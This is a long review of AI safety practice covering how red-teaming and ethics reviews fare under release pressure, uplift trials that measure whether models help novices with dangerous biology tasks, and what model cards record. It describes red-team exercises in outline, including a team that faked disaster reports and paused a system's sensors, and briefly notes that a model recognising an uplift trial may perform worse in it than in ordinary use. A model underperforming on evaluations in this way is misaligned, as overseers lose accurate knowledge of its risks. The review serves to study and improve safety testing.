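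These episodes show how little time staff had for a second round of tests, but not how often companies skipped one. Deng and colleagues cite two later interview studies with similar findings. Practitioners told Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias.

Some ethics staff thought it reasonable to release a product with known faults, because a team cannot foresee every use and learns a lot from customers. They negotiated a schedule for fixing the faults over several releases. This can work for faults that do little damage in the meantime, provided somebody has the authority to stop the next release if a scheduled fix is not ready.

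### Authority that depends on persuasion

Dave, who worked in trust and safety, tried to find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting his results. Ayesha, a PhD student who had worked at several technology companies, needed engineers' help. "You're supposed to ping them," she said, "but you can't ping them too much." Reorganisations could undo these relationships; James, for example, had three bosses during his three-month internship.

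The response to a fault could therefore depend on who raised it and with whom. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent teams and spent their time with willing ones. This is understandable for a small staff, but the teams that avoid scrutiny may well have the worst faults. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that fairness issues "rarely surface" there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

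Staff who could not persuade a team had to drop the matter or make trouble. Sam, who had moved from a large company to a non-profit, said that being very loud about slowing a product down was "a risky thing to do". Dave, who left a company where he had started the ethics work, had expected to notice a problem close to a launch and "basically need to be the whistle-blower", without any protection. Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. The study could overstate how common such fears were, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part, or understate it, because the most frightened probably refused.

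Some of the Chinese testers described pressure from above that they had no chance to argue against. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team, working on weather-forecasting software, first produced fake disaster reports, which leaders thought might be entertaining enough to promote the product on social media. The team also broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The leaders were furious and ordered a halt, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. Ren and colleagues attribute the anger to leaders in one passage and to clients in another, so it is unclear whether the testers' own company or its client stopped the work.

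Some ethics staff did not want the power to stop a product. The scientist who had three months before the launch was frustrated by the compromises but thought that product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This view is defensible, since a risk specialist may undervalue a product's benefits, but it leaves the decision to people whose success depends on the launch.

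### What companies accept and what the public learns

Several participants who worked on generative AI told Ahlawat and colleagues that some of the faults reported in the news after a release were already known inside the company, which had not prioritized fixing them. Another participant agreed with an employer's decision to present a new product as highly experimental, because this left "room for it to mess up" and made the release easier. The word "experimental" warns users that something may go wrong, but it doesn't identify any faults the company already knows about.

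Regulators may learn little more. In *Organization Matters*, university researchers said they reported findings to regulators, while companies largely tried to avoid attention. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the firm would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single the firm out, and that being the safest would spoil the product for customers. Ren and colleagues heard some irony in the remark, and one engineer's view may not be typical of the industry, but the strategy she described would work under any system that punishes only the worst offender.

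### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and Sinha argued that offering red-teaming as an answer to every concern is security theatre, a precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. They acknowledged that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private.

Feffer and Sinha's evidence included six exercises that they found through public reports and news stories. Five tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release a model. Companies often left out the details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked. Only three of the exercises led to published accounts of specific examples, though one company released all 38,961 of its attacks. Feffer and Sinha also argued that employees who test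 models have conflicting interests that may keep them from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually cannot enforce it.

This is good evidence that the public could not check the results, but weaker evidence that the testing had no effect. A company can reasonably release a model after fixing a fault, and a search of public reports could miss a model that a company quietly dropped. Some secrecy is also defensible, since publishing an attack can help other attackers. In all six cases, red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

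Spelda and Stritecky (2025) go further in *Security practices in AI development*, arguing that companies have used model training and red-teaming to support public claims of safety. These methods cannot guarantee safety, they argue, because no red team can try every input and attackers keep finding ways around the training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI nevertheless gave red-teaming a prominent place, which Spelda and Stritecky take as a sign that the practice had changed the public image of AI safety. Their argument is conceptual and relies heavily on Feffer and Sinha for its account of red-teaming, so it adds little independent evidence. A test can also make a product safer without guaranteeing its safety, though it becomes misleading when a company presents it as a guarantee.

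Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose a more practical standard in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They want companies to record each fault, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not caused new problems. Without these steps, they argue, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also accept that a company need not fix every risk its testers find. A company could show that it meets this standard without publishing any attacks, by reporting how many faults its red team found, how many the company repaired and rechecked, and how many it decided to accept.

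By this standard, the boss who wanted the defenders to win is some of the best evidence for the charge, because he tried to decide the result before the test finished. Testing from lists of banned words is a less clear case. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. This method can find real breaches of the rules, but it is poor at finding harms that are not on the list. The audience in these two cases was a manager or a regulator, whereas Feffer and Sinha were mainly concerned with reassurance offered to policymakers and the public.

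### Findings that changed a product

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming and respond with case studies from Microsoft, which come from the team whose usefulness is in question. The interview studies provide better evidence against this skepticism because they include changes described by staff who also complained about their employers.

The applied scientist's ethics team, for example, wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as exciting and easy to sell. After some argument, the product team adopted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system but kept the disputed feature, which the ethics team had most wanted to change.

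Ethics staff had more influence in a crisis. An engineer at a social media company said that product teams cooperated more readily during elections and public unrest, when mistakes could do more damage to the company's reputation. In one such period, the engineer developed a method for telling apart different kinds of sensitive content, and it later grew into a broader project.

An outside standard can have a similar effect. A Chinese tester worked on an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Her team simulated heavy traffic and weak connections, and at first the app did not meet Apple's App Store requirements. She described a lot of pressure and a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The fault concerned reliability more than harm, but the company could not overrule Apple.

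Besides changing the software, the staff of a psychological therapy app offered to talk in person when a test user showed signs of distress, and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. They also shortened the app's psychological questionnaires, because long ones made some users impatient or anxious. More people may finish a short questionnaire, but it may miss problems that the clinical version would detect. The team would need to compare the two versions to find out.

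## Uplift studies: testing whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks

Uplift studies test whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks by comparing the results of people who have access to a model with those of people who don't. Benchmarks and red-teaming mostly test what a model produces. But a model that can provide a lot of information about biology may still be of little use to someone who wants to cause harm, because that person also has to understand the answers, notice the wrong ones and do the work.

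Interest in these trials grew when benchmark scores could no longer help rule out risks. Companies used to show that their models scored worse than experts on biology tests, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties. It was still unclear whether such a model would let novices do laboratory work that they could not do with a search engine.

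In an uplift study, researchers assign participants to two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more determined to begin with. The control group works with ordinary resources, such as the internet, and the other group also gets the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and assessors score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups, which researchers report in percentage points or as a ratio. When the real task is too dangerous, researchers substitute a harmless one or ask for a written plan.

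### Nine difficulties

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The experts had run uplift studies or were running one. The team had approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised controlled trials (RCTs) and seven dealt with worst-case misuse by an attacker. The studies ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Researchers had published nine of the studies and submitted four more for review. They did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

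The experts described nine difficulties, starting with the choice of task. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study worried whether its simulated networks resembled real ones, and asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that there may be many ways to cause a given harm and that a trial can usually test only one. Finding no uplift by that route does not rule out uplift by the others.

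Researchers must also decide what the control group may use, because uplift is measured relative to that group. An interviewee gave the example of studies of the AI coding tool Copilot, since programmers already had software that completed their lines of code. If researchers compare each new model only with the previous one, they can miss a large total increase. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 13, 16 and 19 per cent succeed with three successive models. Each model adds only three percentage points, but the third nearly doubles the original rate. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

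Recruiting representative participants is hard. Researchers can't run trials with actual terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and skills. Even a study of lawyers had to recruit law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from an AI company thought a complete novice would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A trial can therefore underestimate how much a model will help people who have had time to practise.

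Paskov and colleagues consider the difficulty most specific to AI to be that the model can change during a study. A drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial, but a company can update a model or its safety filters without telling the researchers. The interviewee with the cybersecurity study noticed that nominally the same model had started to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Over three months, the interviewee said, "you're comparing apples and oranges." If everyone with access gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still valid, but the result describes a changing product rather than a single model.

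Participants' behaviour creates two further difficulties. People in the control group may secretly use AI, which is far easier to obtain than an experimental drug, or pick up tips from people who have it. Participants also know whether they have a model, so their expectations of AI may affect how hard they try.

The last two arise after the trial. Published accounts often leave out basic facts, and one interviewee complained about having to guess them from model cards: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Readers may also use a result to draw conclusions about something the trial did not measure. Another interviewee distinguished between how well people use AI for a task now and how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A trial measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model often needs to know the second. Researchers also cannot simply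 repeat the trial when a new model comes out, as they could with a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new participants.

### What "no significant uplift" leaves open

Suppose the invented company recruits 110 novices and gives half of them its new model. Everyone attempts a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. About 10 per cent succeed with the internet alone and 20 per cent with the model, which is five or six people against eleven. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is:

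√(0.10 × 0.90 / 55 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 55) ≈ 0.067

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But the best estimate is that the model doubled the success rate, and the data are compatible with a much larger effect.

Even if the model doubles the rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial of this size, with 55 people in each group, has only about a 30 per cent chance of a significant result. For an 80 per cent chance, the company would need about 200 people in each group.

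The researcher who ran the trial might write, "Success rose from 10 to 20 per cent, but with 110 participants we can't rule out either no effect or a much larger one." A manager might then shorten this to "the trial found no significant uplift", which is accurate, but many readers will take "significant" to mean "large". In the safety document, this becomes "testing showed that the model does not help novices", which the trial did not show. The marketing department could use the same data to write that the model doubles a beginner's chance of success, which also leaves out the confidence interval.

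### The wording of a large laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Two of the researchers also worked on the interview study. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks with no instructions beyond the goals and safety rules. The main measure was whether participants completed three of the tasks, which together stood in for a potentially dangerous procedure. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

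The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result is more informative in percentage points. A standard method for small counts gives an interval of roughly −10 to +7 points for the difference. This excludes both the increase of about 21 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15 points that experts and practised forecasters had predicted. It does not exclude a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, which would matter a good deal if each success could be a catastrophe.

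The group with AI tended to do better on other measures. It generally got further through the steps of each task, and it did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these four differences was statistically significant among all participants. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

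The table compares how the trial's own authors and a developer described the outcome.

| Where | Wording | What it conveys about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Results section of the paper | No "significant difference" in the main outcome | The ratio of 0.79 and its interval |
| Conclusion of the paper's abstract | AI "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" | Nothing in the sentence itself; earlier in the abstract, both success rates and a P value, but no interval for the main outcome |
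| Active Site's summary | No statistically significant advantage | Wide intervals, and a warning that one or two lucky participants could swing the result |
| Anthropic's announcement of a new safety policy | "results remain ambiguous" | No figures; newer models appear before such studies finish |

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is the summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. It describes the role of chance more plainly than the abstract does, but beside the main result it gives a "best estimate" of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the one from the later statistical model, which uses information from the other tasks to help estimate success on these three. The method is defensible, but it gives a narrower range than the planned analysis, and its central estimate is an increase of about a third, whereas the planned analysis estimated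 a decrease. The summary does not mention that there were two analyses.

In its policy announcement, Anthropic (2026) did not name the "extensive wet-lab trial" it had supported, but it was almost certainly this one. The announcement came six days after the paper. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the charity Sentinel Bio, and Hong and colleagues list both organizations as funders. Anthropic could have cited the trial as evidence that its models were safe, since the main result pointed that way. Instead, it called the results "ambiguous", which is more cautious than the paper's abstract and closer to the data. But the only reason it singled out for the ambiguity was that more powerful models arrive before a study ends.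 The paper also cites the small number of successes, which would have left the result uncertain even if no new model had appeared.

The concern about newer models was still justified. The researchers added GPT-5 to the trial on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, while the 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice contributed to the low success rates, the result may already be out of date.

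### Developers' own trials

Anthropic has also tested whether its models help people write plans for an attack. A summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives plans written with Claude Opus 4 a score of 63 per cent, plus or minus 13, against 25 per cent for plans written with the internet alone. This is an uplift of 2.53 times, below the threshold of 2.8 the company had set for stricter safeguards. The table does not include the number of participants, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) gives it as eight to ten in each group.

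The threshold corresponds to a score of 70 per cent. Anthropic does not explain the 13 in the table, but if it is a margin of error, the score could be anywhere from 50 to 76 per cent, so the trial does not show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42 per cent, plus or minus 11, so its whole range is below the threshold.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 anyway and said in the report that it remained very uncertain about the real risk. It also noted in the table that it had not repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the newer model under discussion, and that every participant had made critical errors. Someone quoting the 2.53 could easily leave these qualifiers out. The figure compares scores for written plans, so it does not mean that people with the model were 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

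*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions and did biology tasks on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The laboratory trial's ratio of 0.79 does not contradict this, because people can answer a question correctly and still fail at the laboratory work.

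The same table of earlier research omits a qualifier from one result. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no evidence of uplift, but added that the pilot "did not provide strong evidence one way or another". The table includes the sample size but gives the finding only as "No evidence of uplift".

A developer can also state the qualifier and drop it in the same sentence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used a new model called Beam and ten used a rival, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a dangerous biological task. The developer warned that estimates from 20 people were uncertain, but then wrote that, because of the small sample and an outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". A small sample is a reason to conclude less, yet this is the most reassuring conclusion available. The trial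 also had no group without AI, so it could show whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3 but not how much either added to an internet search. The conclusion might be reasonable if all 20 plans were hopeless by some fixed standard, but it would then rest on the quality of the plans rather than the size of the sample.

### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. This would prevent model changes from making results within a study hard to compare, but the findings could apply to a model that few people still use. METR counted four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial.

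The experts proposed standard rules about which tools the control group may use, laptops that block AI, and an amnesty for participants who admit to cheating. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that block AI, and only four of the 76 people in their control group reported occasional use of AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. But a strict ban makes the comparison less realistic each year, as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines.

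Researchers can reduce differences in skill by training everybody first, or they can measure skill and adjust for it in the analysis. The laboratory trial included four hours of training, yet 40 per cent of participants with AI access never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at the one task the researchers could test, though some may have asked more questions because they were stuck. Training participants also does not show what a determined attacker could learn in a year.

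Other proposals would help some studies more than others. A company that releases a product to one group of customers before another can compare the two groups with little extra work, which suits research on office work but hardly research on weapons. Shared libraries of tasks would make trials easier to compare, and scoring each step separately would show progress even when few people finish the task. For secret studies, the experts suggested advisory boards and fuller reports for approved readers, though everyone else would still have to trust the summary.

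None of these remedies directly addresses the number of participants. Paskov and colleagues left statistical validity out of their framework because the interviewees' concerns were not about estimation, but a trial of the median size could easily miss a doubling of a low success rate. Combining several trials that use the same tasks could give a more precise estimate, provided the models were similar enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises a problem that is not among the nine: a model that recognises an uplift trial may perform worse in it than in ordinary use.

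Recording predictions before a trial makes it harder to reinterpret the result conveniently. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the laboratory trial's results. Most expected more uplift than the trial found, and according to METR, several people then somewhat lowered their risk estimates. A company could likewise state before a trial what result would make it delay a release or add safeguards.

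Large trials take longer than companies usually have before a release. One of the trial's authors reports in METR's account that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests used for each release are still reliable. Between trials, a company would release models based on the quick tests, and it would tighten its safeguards if a trial turned out badly. This works only if the company can still change the safeguards, which it cannot do for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

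## Writing model cards: what is recorded and what is left out

Somebody has to write up the tests a company finishes before a release, often in a model card. At the invented company, that person may never have met the nurses.

### What a card was meant to show

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every model they release. Makers of electronic components already supplied datasheets on how a part performs under different test conditions, but people choosing a machine learning model had nothing similar and often learned of faults only after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and others then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

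The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, developers should also list uses the model is not meant for, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys.

Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break their results down by group, with a margin of error where possible, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose 900 of the invented company's 1,000 questions concerned adults and produced 20 of the 30 dangerous answers, while the other 100 concerned children and produced 10. The overall rate of dangerous answers is 3 per cent, but it is 2.2 per cent for adults and 10 per cent for children. With only 100 questions, the 95 per cent interval for children is wide, at roughly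 6 to 17 per cent, but all of it is above the overall rate.

They also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976 to show why. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work could not have discriminated against Black women. The judges overlooked that the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

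One of the two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups that way. The card also records that the test data had no labels for race or skin type. Other researchers had found these to be a source of errors, but nobody has tested this program for such errors.

Even so, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report who labelled the data, and how far the labellers agreed, in the dataset's documentation rather than on the model card. The invented company could therefore complete every section of its card without mentioning that the nurses disagreed about 68 of the 80 answers that at least one of them marked as dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise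 cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits.

### Why practitioners leave things out

For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners about model cards and similar documents. Eight worked at very large technology companies, 12 at companies that sell AI platforms and four at consultancies. Both researchers worked for the Partnership on AI, which runs a project to promote documentation, and they chose people whose jobs already involved it. The interviewees therefore probably leaned towards supporting documentation, which makes their complaints about it more convincing than their praise.

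People got little personal benefit from writing model cards. Some engineers saw documentation as non-technical work that did not count towards performance reviews or promotion. A participant who led documentation at a large company said engineers who had the details in their heads wondered, "why do I have to take the time to write it?" Their colleagues needed those details in writing when the engineers left. One model had changed many times within a few months, and after its owner quit, the team struggled to update the documentation.

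Companies also hesitated to explain how their models worked, because they regarded this as proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues had accepted that developers might withhold such sensitive details. Confidentiality is a reasonable reason to leave out training methods, but a weaker one for leaving out test results, since a failure rate reveals little about how a model works.

A policy manager at a large company said that teams had great difficulty seeing why a card's questions were relevant to their work, and blamed a gap between people who build AI every day and the harm it might cause. But some of the questions are hard to answer even for a willing writer. Several participants struggled to predict how others might use or misuse their models, and one said that "we don't know what we don't know". Nine of the 24 participants used public templates. One team shortened its template because it had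 too many questions, some of them difficult. Chang and Custis do not report which questions the team cut, but the difficult ones were probably among them.

Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Using model cards for ethical reflection*, compared the ethical issues that developers thought about with the ones they wrote down. *Evaluating approaches for developers’ ethical reasoning and communication about Machine Learning models* (Nunes, 2021), a master's thesis evidently about the same study, describes the design. Eight people with graduate degrees in computer science each imagined leading a team building a model, either to approve loans or to score university applicants. They read a short outline of four principles of medical ethics, filled in the nine sections of a model card and answered questions about it. In a separate session, they used a different tool on the other scenario.

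The developers were reluctant to let the model make decisions entirely on its own, unlike participants in earlier studies. They recorded only some of the ethical issues they had considered. Commercial pressure cannot explain the omissions, because they had no employer, lawyer or launch date to worry about. The instructions might explain some of them, because the researchers had asked for a list of topics without details. The study also cannot show how much of the reflection came from filling in the card, since the outline of ethical principles and the interviewer's questions could have prompted it.

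### What published cards contain

In the largest count of published cards, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models that were on the Hugging Face website on 1 October 2022, or about 43 per cent. They used keywords to detect which sections each writer had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
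|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, most cards had no recognisable section on limitations, and slightly more than half had none on evaluation. These gaps matter more than gaps in the cards of models that nobody uses. Keyword searches can miss a limitation mentioned under another heading, so somewhat more cards may cover these topics than were counted.

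An evaluation section may also contain little. Liang and colleagues detected actual results in only 26.9 per cent of evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all cards (0.154 × 0.269). They noted that writers tended to give one score for a whole test set, which Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to prevent. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review of 22 empirical studies, reports that less than 30 per cent of model cards contain evaluation results, apparently based on the 26.9 per cent figure. That is true, but the original figure was a share of evaluation sections, so readers of the review would think that results were much more common than they were.

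Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 model documents by hand for a smaller study, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. The sample included 30 documents that were not labelled as model cards. Only 32 per cent of the documents mentioned situations in which people should not use the model, and 35 per cent discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10 per cent described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem. The researchers first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but they disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether the topic was there. The percentages therefore include documents with very thin statements. In one company's card, the writer stated that the team had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not mention other sources of bias or any check for fairness.

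Some companies did much better. In its card for a program that finds people in images, Nvidia warned that the program might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20 per cent hidden, and in dark scenes. A customer with a badly lit car park would know from this card to test the program before relying on it.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) had similar results in *Model Cards Revisited*. They compiled 43 ethical requirements from published guidelines and documentation frameworks and looked for them in ten model cards. They chose five at random from cards that earlier researchers had praised and five from models popular in early 2025. The cards focused on what the models could do and how reliable they were. They contained almost nothing about fairness, and nothing about how users could understand the model's decisions or about trade-offs between competing aims.

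Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools. That would fit the pattern, but the researchers interviewed no developers and studied only ten cards. Some of the missing items also depend on the finished product. For example, the company that builds a chatbot usually decides whether to tell users they are talking to an AI, and that company may not have made the model.

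### From a test to a reader

The table shows four steps that could turn the nurses' test into a general assurance, and how good the evidence is for each.

| Step | At the invented company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A template determines the headings | The card has a space for a score but none for disagreement among raters | Observed in templates and published cards |
| A writer condenses the test | "1,000 medical questions, 3 per cent unsafe" | Observed in the exercise with eight developers, and reported in interviews |
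| Reviewers cut or soften the text | "The model rarely gives dangerous advice" | Inferred |
| Readers apply the text to their own use | A pharmacy chain in Spain relies on it for questions in Spanish | Misunderstanding observed, this particular mistake inferred |

A template can add information to a model card as well as exclude it. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that exactly matched the templates of two model-building tools, which had estimated the carbon emissions and generated the section automatically. Most people who wrote their own cards left the subject out.

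Winecoff and Bogen report that writers under time pressure sometimes left questions blank or copied answers from documents about other systems. Some misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and so declared that it was not a concern. The writer may also have had no part in the tests. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This gives developers a reason to publish a card, but not necessarily a candid one. The experiment did not measure whether people used the models more safely.

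No researcher in these studies observed a lawyer or manager softening a model card. Winecoff and Bogen conjecture that practitioners might fear legal or public relations trouble if they recorded possible harms. The closest evidence they cite is an ethnography of an organisation where business demands largely determined the documentation. Staff who labelled data understood that racial identity is complex, but the organisation still recorded race in fixed, non-overlapping categories. This shows that managers decided what went into a record, but it doesn't show them toning down a safety finding. Ethics staff described company lawyers as having a lot of power, so it would be surprising if lawyers never edited a card.

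Writers may also leave out a risk for reasons of their own. Some felt unqualified to speculate about how other people would use a model. Others worried that listing ethical concerns would give readers a false sense of security, presumably because readers might assume the list was complete. The absence of a risk from a model card is therefore not evidence that somebody removed it.

Model cards can also be hard for readers to understand. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) pointed out that analysts without training in machine learning were adopting language models whose documentation was written mainly for specialists. They designed interactive cards that let readers try the model as well as read about it. Winecoff and Bogen report a study in which a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. People who misunderstand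 the purpose are unlikely to notice that a test was only in English. About two thirds of the documents Bhat and colleagues read did not mention any unsuitable uses, so even a careful reader would have to guess where a result stops applying.

### Gaps that documentation helps teams find

Documentation can also improve a model before anyone outside the company reads it. Participants told Chang and Custis that it helped teams find gaps and possible biases. One said that rigorous testing before release gave a team more confidence that its model would not "go haywire", but a team can do that testing without writing a card. The card itself helps if an empty section prompts the team to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

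Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment in which practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Practitioners without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan. The documentation seems to have been a useful reminder, but the right question from a colleague might have worked as well.

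Bhat and colleagues built a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside the code while a data scientist works. In a test with 16 participants, those who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and the setting in which people would use the model. The timing may matter as much as the card's questions, because a developer who notices an empty section on evaluation data during the work can still collect the data, instead of only reporting at release that it is missing.

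Some of the companies in Chang and Custis's study required documentation before a launch review or included it in what a team had to deliver. These rules give engineers a reason to write the documentation, but they can also lead them to copy answers unless a reviewer compares the card with the test records.

### What has changed since 2022

The 24 interviews and the count of 32,111 cards describe practice before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector had one task, so its developers could list its intended uses in a few lines, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. The largest developers now publish much longer system cards and, in some cases, risk reports.

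Practitioners in 2022 wanted software that would gather information for the card as they worked. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has a language model write the card itself. This could get cards written even when engineers see no benefit in writing them, but Winecoff and Bogen warn that the reasons for design decisions are hard to record automatically. If nobody at the invented company wrote down why it used a majority vote among the nurses, a language model can only leave the reason out or invent one.

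For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that combines about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. They based it on a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10 people according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text). The site lets a reader trace a score to the exact test behind it. A reader could find, for example, that the 0.994 a developer reported for GPT-5 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, came from a smaller version called MATH-500.

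96.5 per cent of records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The most common omissions were the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the site had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' entries included 16.6 per cent of them on average. Much of the data came from leaderboards and automatic converters, so it may lack settings that developers published elsewhere, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard lacks them too.

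Reuel and colleagues also report that documentation for the typical benchmark was only 10.7 per cent complete. This figure needs more caution, because they matched descriptions to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark was therefore probably one without a matched description, even if its developers had published one.

For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold does not vary with the size of the test. Safety benchmarks relied less than most on developers as the only source, which was the case for 0.8 per cent of their results, compared with 15.1 per cent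 for tests of AI agents.

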